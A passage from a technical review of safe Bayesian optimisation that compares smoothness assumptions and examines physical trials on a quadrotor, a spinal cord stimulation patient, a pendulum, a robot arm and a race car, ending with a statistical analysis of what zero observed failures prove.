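There are also functions with no useful L. Ground height jumps at the edge of a rock or a wall, so L is infinite on a continuous map. On a grid it is finite but may be so large that the agent cannot leave the seed set. Instability causes a similar problem even where there is no visible obstacle. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* gives the example of a system whose distance from its target is multiplied by a number a at every step. After 100,000 steps, a starting distance of 1 has shrunk to 0.00005 if a is 0.9999 and grown to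 about 22,000 if a is 1.0001. The average slope of the final distance with respect to a is therefore more than 100 million between these two values.

Such cases do not justify going back to the norm, which grows at least as sharply. A function with a jump has no finite norm under any continuous kernel, and the unstable system was an example of a large norm. Learning the bound does not solve the problem either, since readings from the stable side reveal little about what happens just beyond it.

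Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, restate the case for using the Lipschitz constant L to control engineers, but add no new tests. The constant can come from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, and engineers have long used such limits to model unknown systems. They accept that practitioners must judge the assumption case by case. For the rover, a geologist can say whether the ground is likely to drop by more than half a metre within a metre, and colleagues would notice if the geologist were wrong.

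The objection is strongest when L replaces B in an algorithm that does not otherwise need L. SafeOpt and SafeMDP already need L. The SafeMDP theorem assumes L, a noise limit and B, and LoSBO's safety proof drops only B. Anyone willing to rely on the SafeMDP theorem has therefore already accepted every assumption LoSBO needs to be safe, but by switching to LoSBO they would lose the guarantee that exploration eventually reaches everything it could.

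## Trials on physical systems and patients

On a real machine, nobody knows the true safety function. Experimenters learn of a violation only if something visibly goes wrong, such as a crash, or if a noisy reading falls below the threshold. They therefore count a slightly unsafe setting as safe if noise pushes its reading above the threshold. They also can't check the kernel against the true safety function, so a physical trial tests the engineer's choices together with the algorithm.

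### Tuning a quadrotor in flight

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use SafeOpt on a real robot, a small commercial four-rotor drone. They tuned two gains, which set how strongly the drone reacts to its position error and its speed in one horizontal direction. Separate controllers handled the other directions. In each evaluation, the drone had 5 seconds to move 1 metre while overhead cameras tracked it. A computer then gave the flight a single score that penalised errors in position, speed and tilt, as well as control effort. This score served as both the reward and the safety function, because an unstable drone would normally score badly.

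SafeOpt could choose from 10,000 pairs of gains, some of them certain to crash the drone. The seed set was a single pair that kept the drone stable but performed poorly. SafeOpt certified other pairs directly from their Gaussian process intervals, with a multiplier of 2 and no Lipschitz constant. An ordinary optimiser would have started where uncertainty was greatest, with a pair that makes the drone unstable. SafeOpt made its first three flights close to the seed, then spread out, and finally concentrated on the best region. None of the 30 evaluations fell below the threshold. A map of the results shows samples across the whole safe region, but the paper doesn't report how many pairs SafeOpt certified.

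The cameras were precise, so most of the noise came from small differences in the drone's starting position. The size of this noise is hard to determine because two accounts of the flights disagree. Berkenkamp and colleagues set its standard deviation to 10% of the initial controller's cost. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2021) describes the same flights but gives 10% of the initial performance score, which it defines in a way that makes the score a twentieth of that cost, so the standard deviation would be 0.5% of the cost. The smaller figure fits the flights better. With the larger one, the algorithm would have needed about 20 readings at the seed before the seed's lower bound reached the threshold, because the seed's score was above the threshold by only 5% of the initial cost.

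### A danger the safety function did not measure

The 2021 paper extends SafeOpt to several safety constraints, each with its own Gaussian process. The algorithm certifies a setting only if it satisfies every constraint at the chosen confidence. The experiments, from 2016, used the same drone. After the first run, the algorithm tuned a more sophisticated controller with two settings, a time constant and a damping ratio. A smaller time constant makes the drone correct errors more aggressively.

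| Task | Safety limits | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1 metre, simple controller | Overall score, including control effort | 30 evaluations, no violations |
| Move 1 metre, new controller | Tracking error only | Serious crash, run abandoned |
| The same | Tracking error, and angular velocity of at most 0.5 radians per second | No violations |
| Fly a circle at 1 metre per second | Average tracking error of at most 0.2 metres, and the same limit on angular velocity | No violations |
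| Fly the circle faster | The same | No violations, speed raised to 1.8 metres per second |

The crash happened despite cautious settings. The run started from a time constant of 0.9, and the kernel's length scale was 0.05, which Berkenkamp and colleagues chose to encourage caution and later found conservative. The algorithm still reached time constants as low as 0.3, a distance of 12 length scales. The danger did not show in the tracking error along the way, because a more aggressive drone follows its target more closely. But high gains also amplify measurement noise, which eventually made the drone crash. Performance then dropped abruptly, violating the model's smoothness assumption.

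The first controller had avoided this problem because its score penalised control effort, so the score got worse before the drone became unstable. For the second controller, Berkenkamp and colleagues added a limit on angular velocity, since a drone about to lose control tends to oscillate. The 1-metre move is difficult at less than 0.4 radians per second, so even good settings were within 0.1 radians per second of the limit. With the added limit, the algorithm avoided the most aggressive settings and tried higher damping ratios, which allowed a slightly smaller time constant within both limits.

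The value of a safety function for cautious exploration therefore has to worsen gradually as a failure approaches. If it changes only when the failure happens, the agent has nothing to extrapolate from, however accurate the measurements are.

In the last experiment, the algorithm looked for safe settings at speeds the drone had not yet flown. It treated speed as an extra input to the kernel, so data from the circle at 1 metre per second also informed its estimates for slightly higher speeds. At each step it chose the highest speed for which it could certify at least one setting as safe. The speed rose by 80% before any further increase would have exceeded the limit on tracking error. This is the clearest measure of growth in any of the drone experiments, although the paper does not say how many flights it took.

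Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the kernel settings before each experiment, because refitting them to the data during a run can produce confidence intervals that don't contain the true function. They acknowledge that their constant multiplier, like SafeMDP's, roughly limits the failure probability per evaluation rather than over the whole run. If all 30 evaluations in the first run had been borderline and independent, the chance of at least one violation would have been about 50%, but most were probably well inside the safe region.

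### Spinal cord stimulation

Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, tested StageOpt, an algorithm related to SafeOpt, on a patient with tetraplegia from a spinal cord injury. An implant with 32 electrodes stimulated the spinal cord to help the patient grip. A bad pattern of stimulation can be painful and may set back rehabilitation. StageOpt first expands the certified safe set, then looks for the best option inside it. This suits problems where safety and benefit have different scales, such as comfort and grip strength.

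The patient took part in 564 trials over ten weeks, each testing one pattern of active electrodes. For each pattern, the researchers searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes for the best combination. The algorithm learned which patterns helped more from comparisons between them, not from absolute scores. It never chose an unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had found the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. Sui and colleagues do not report the noise level, seed set or multiplier for the clinical trial, so readers cannot tell how cautious the algorithm was.

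After about 400 trials, a curve fitted to the benefit of the chosen patterns rose clearly above the physicians' best choice. This is encouraging for a single patient, but if the trials were evenly spaced, the 400th took place in the eighth week, and by then the patient might have gripped better with any pattern. The physicians' choice is plotted as a fixed line, with no indication of whether anyone tested it again late in the experiment. The paper also concludes that StageOpt explored a larger safe region than the physicians did, but it doesn't give the size of the physicians' region.

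Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition and responses stay the same. This assumption affects safety as well as benefit. StageOpt, like SafeMDP, intersects each new confidence interval with all the earlier ones, so a lower bound from the first week still applies in the tenth. If the patient became more sensitive to a pattern in the meantime, the algorithm would continue to treat it as safe.

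### Any setting can come next

In all these trials, the agent chooses settings and can try any of them at any time. After a flight with poor gains, the drone can return to the original gains for its next flight. The physicians can switch from one stimulation pattern to any other. The agent therefore can't get stuck in a setting the way a rover could get stuck in the crater on the Mars map.

The trials therefore test the inference from visited to unvisited points, which SafeOpt and SafeMDP share, but not whether an agent can safely reach a new state or return from it. A drone moves through states as it flies, but the algorithm chooses only the gains for the whole flight and leaves the movement to the controller.

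For the patient, the distinction is less clear. If a pattern did harm that returning to an earlier setting could not undo, every later pattern would act on a changed patient. Sui and colleagues suggest including such changes in future work, which would make the task a reinforcement learning problem of the kind SafeMDP addresses.

### A pendulum with a learned multiplier

Newer trials have replaced parts of the method that researchers took for granted in the early ones, including the fixed multiplier. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, which estimates the RKHS norm from data, includes a test on a Furuta pendulum. In this device a motor turns a horizontal arm, and a controller has to keep a rod at the end of the arm balanced upright. The algorithm tuned two of the controller's parameters, and the safety function measured the controller's performance.

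The seed set was again a single setting, and the assumed noise level was 0.01, compared with a prior standard deviation of 1. All 30 iterations were safe, and the controller improved significantly. The paper shows the explored region in a figure but does not give its size.

The algorithm recalculated its multiplier after every reading. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* doesn't list the values, but its formula adds the estimated norm to a noise part, which with these settings is at most about 1.2 after 30 readings. Unless the estimated norm was very small, the safety of the trial depended mainly on whether that estimate was high enough. The algorithm estimated the norm separately for the whole range of settings and for three boxes around each reading, whose sides were 15%, 30% and 45% of the range.

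This trial was closer to the theory than the early ones because it did not use the fixed multiplier that Fiedler and colleagues had shown to be unreliable. But the stated guarantee of safety for a whole run was only about 89%, and an algorithm that falls well short of that level could easily have completed a single run without a safety violation.

### A robot arm among unknown objects

Shinde and colleagues repeated their simulated table-crossing task with a real robot arm, which used a spatula to push past crisp cans. They filled the cans with different amounts of rock and packing foam, so that cans of the same size differed in weight and balance. The arm moved in steps of 1 centimetre, and a camera tracked printed markers to measure how far each can tilted.

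Shinde and colleagues model safety as a function of where the arm is relative to the can, because every push moves a can and a model based on positions on the table would soon be out of date. Data from pushing a can from the left remain useful after the can has moved. Each can has its own Gaussian process, and the arm may go only where the worst of the predictions is acceptable.

They also had to deal with the problem that had caused the drone's crash. A can does not tilt until the arm touches it, so tilt alone gives no advance warning. The safety function therefore adds a penalty for being close to a can, which rises smoothly to a maximum of 5 at contact. The threshold is 23, so a can touching the arm reaches it at a tilt of 18 degrees.

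The trial used two layouts, one with the cans further apart and one that required more pushing. In both, the arm started in a safe area on one side of the table and reached the other side without tilting any can too far. A comparison method that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over, so the task was not trivially safe, but a method that ignores safety is a weak baseline. The noise level, the multiplier, the number of runs and the size of the certified region are not reported for the hardware trial.

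The arm has to travel to the places where it learns, which the drone's algorithm does not require, but the trial does not test returnability because the continuous-movement version of the method does not require it. Shinde and colleagues add that even in the version that includes returnability, a guaranteed way back can disappear when there are several objects. Each can's safe region moves with the can, so the overlap between regions may shrink and cut off the route the arm came by.

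### A race car that learns how it moves

In the trial by Vignola and colleagues, an agent had to drive a remote-controlled race car to a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The unknown was how the agent's actions would move the car. The computer sent commands 60 times a second, but both the car's response and the cameras tracking it were delayed. To compensate, the agent used the last five measurements of the car's state at every step, a total of 45 numbers.

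The agent started from a policy and a model trained on recorded drives of the real car, rather than from a seed set of individual states, and continued to learn while driving. The trial replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble of neural networks, so there was no confidence multiplier. The agent had to satisfy the cost limit under every network's predictions. The safety theorem assumes a Gaussian process and does not cover this version.

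Over three runs, the car earned more reward than the initial policy and, according to Vignola and colleagues, stayed safe throughout. Safety was measured by the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres, and the limit applied to the expected total, so a light bump could still count as safe. The car lost more energy in collisions during training when the agent relied only on the ensemble's average prediction, which supports the idea behind all these methods that an agent should allow for its uncertainty.

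A person puts the car back at the start after each episode, whereas a SafeMDP agent has to find its own way back. None of these trials, early or recent, required a physical robot to certify a return route before entering a new state.

### What zero failures prove

Apart from the drone's crash, the trials report no violations of their safety limits. If the trials are independent, the same upper limit applies as for simulated runs without a failure, namely the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is 5%. Taking logarithms gives a simple rule for it:

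n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Thirty trials without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10% (9.5% without the approximation).

If the 564 trials with the patient were independent, the limit would be about 0.5%. But like the steps of SafeMDP's Mars run, successive evaluations in one run are not independent, because they share one machine or patient and one model. Suppose the kernel is badly wrong for one machine in five, and half of the evaluations on those machines are unsafe and none on the others are. The average failure rate is then 10%. Thirty independent trials at that rate would all be safe only 4% of the time, but 30 evaluations on one randomly chosen machine would all be safe 80% of the time.

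The method also makes trial results dependent on each other. It can infer that an untried setting is safe only because neighbouring settings have similar values. That similarity makes a safe result likely next to a setting already found safe, so the second result adds less evidence than an independent trial would.

The risk also changes during a run, and is greatest when the algorithm tries settings at the edge of the certified set. The drone's first flights were close to a setting already known to be safe, and its last ones refined the best setting found. The physicians judged the patient's safe region complete after 300 to 400 trials, so the remaining 164 to 264 involved little further exploration. Those later trials add to n but provide almost no evidence about the risk of expanding the safe set.

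Thirty evaluations without a safety violation are evidence against a high risk per evaluation, even if the evaluations were not independent. If each had carried at least a 9.5% risk regardless of what came before, the chance of seeing no violations would have been at most 5%. But the result cannot rule out a hidden error that happened not to matter on this machine, or one that would have appeared with further exploration.

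The first drone experiment, the pendulum experiment and the patient's treatment each provide only one trial of a guarantee that covers a whole run, and one trial rules out almost no failure rates. If the race car's three runs were independent, they would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 63%, with 95% confidence, but they used the same car and obstacle. Showing with the same confidence that StageOpt chooses an unsafe pattern for fewer than 5% of patients would require 59 patients without a single unsafe pattern. Treating them one at a time, for ten weeks each, would take more than 11 years.
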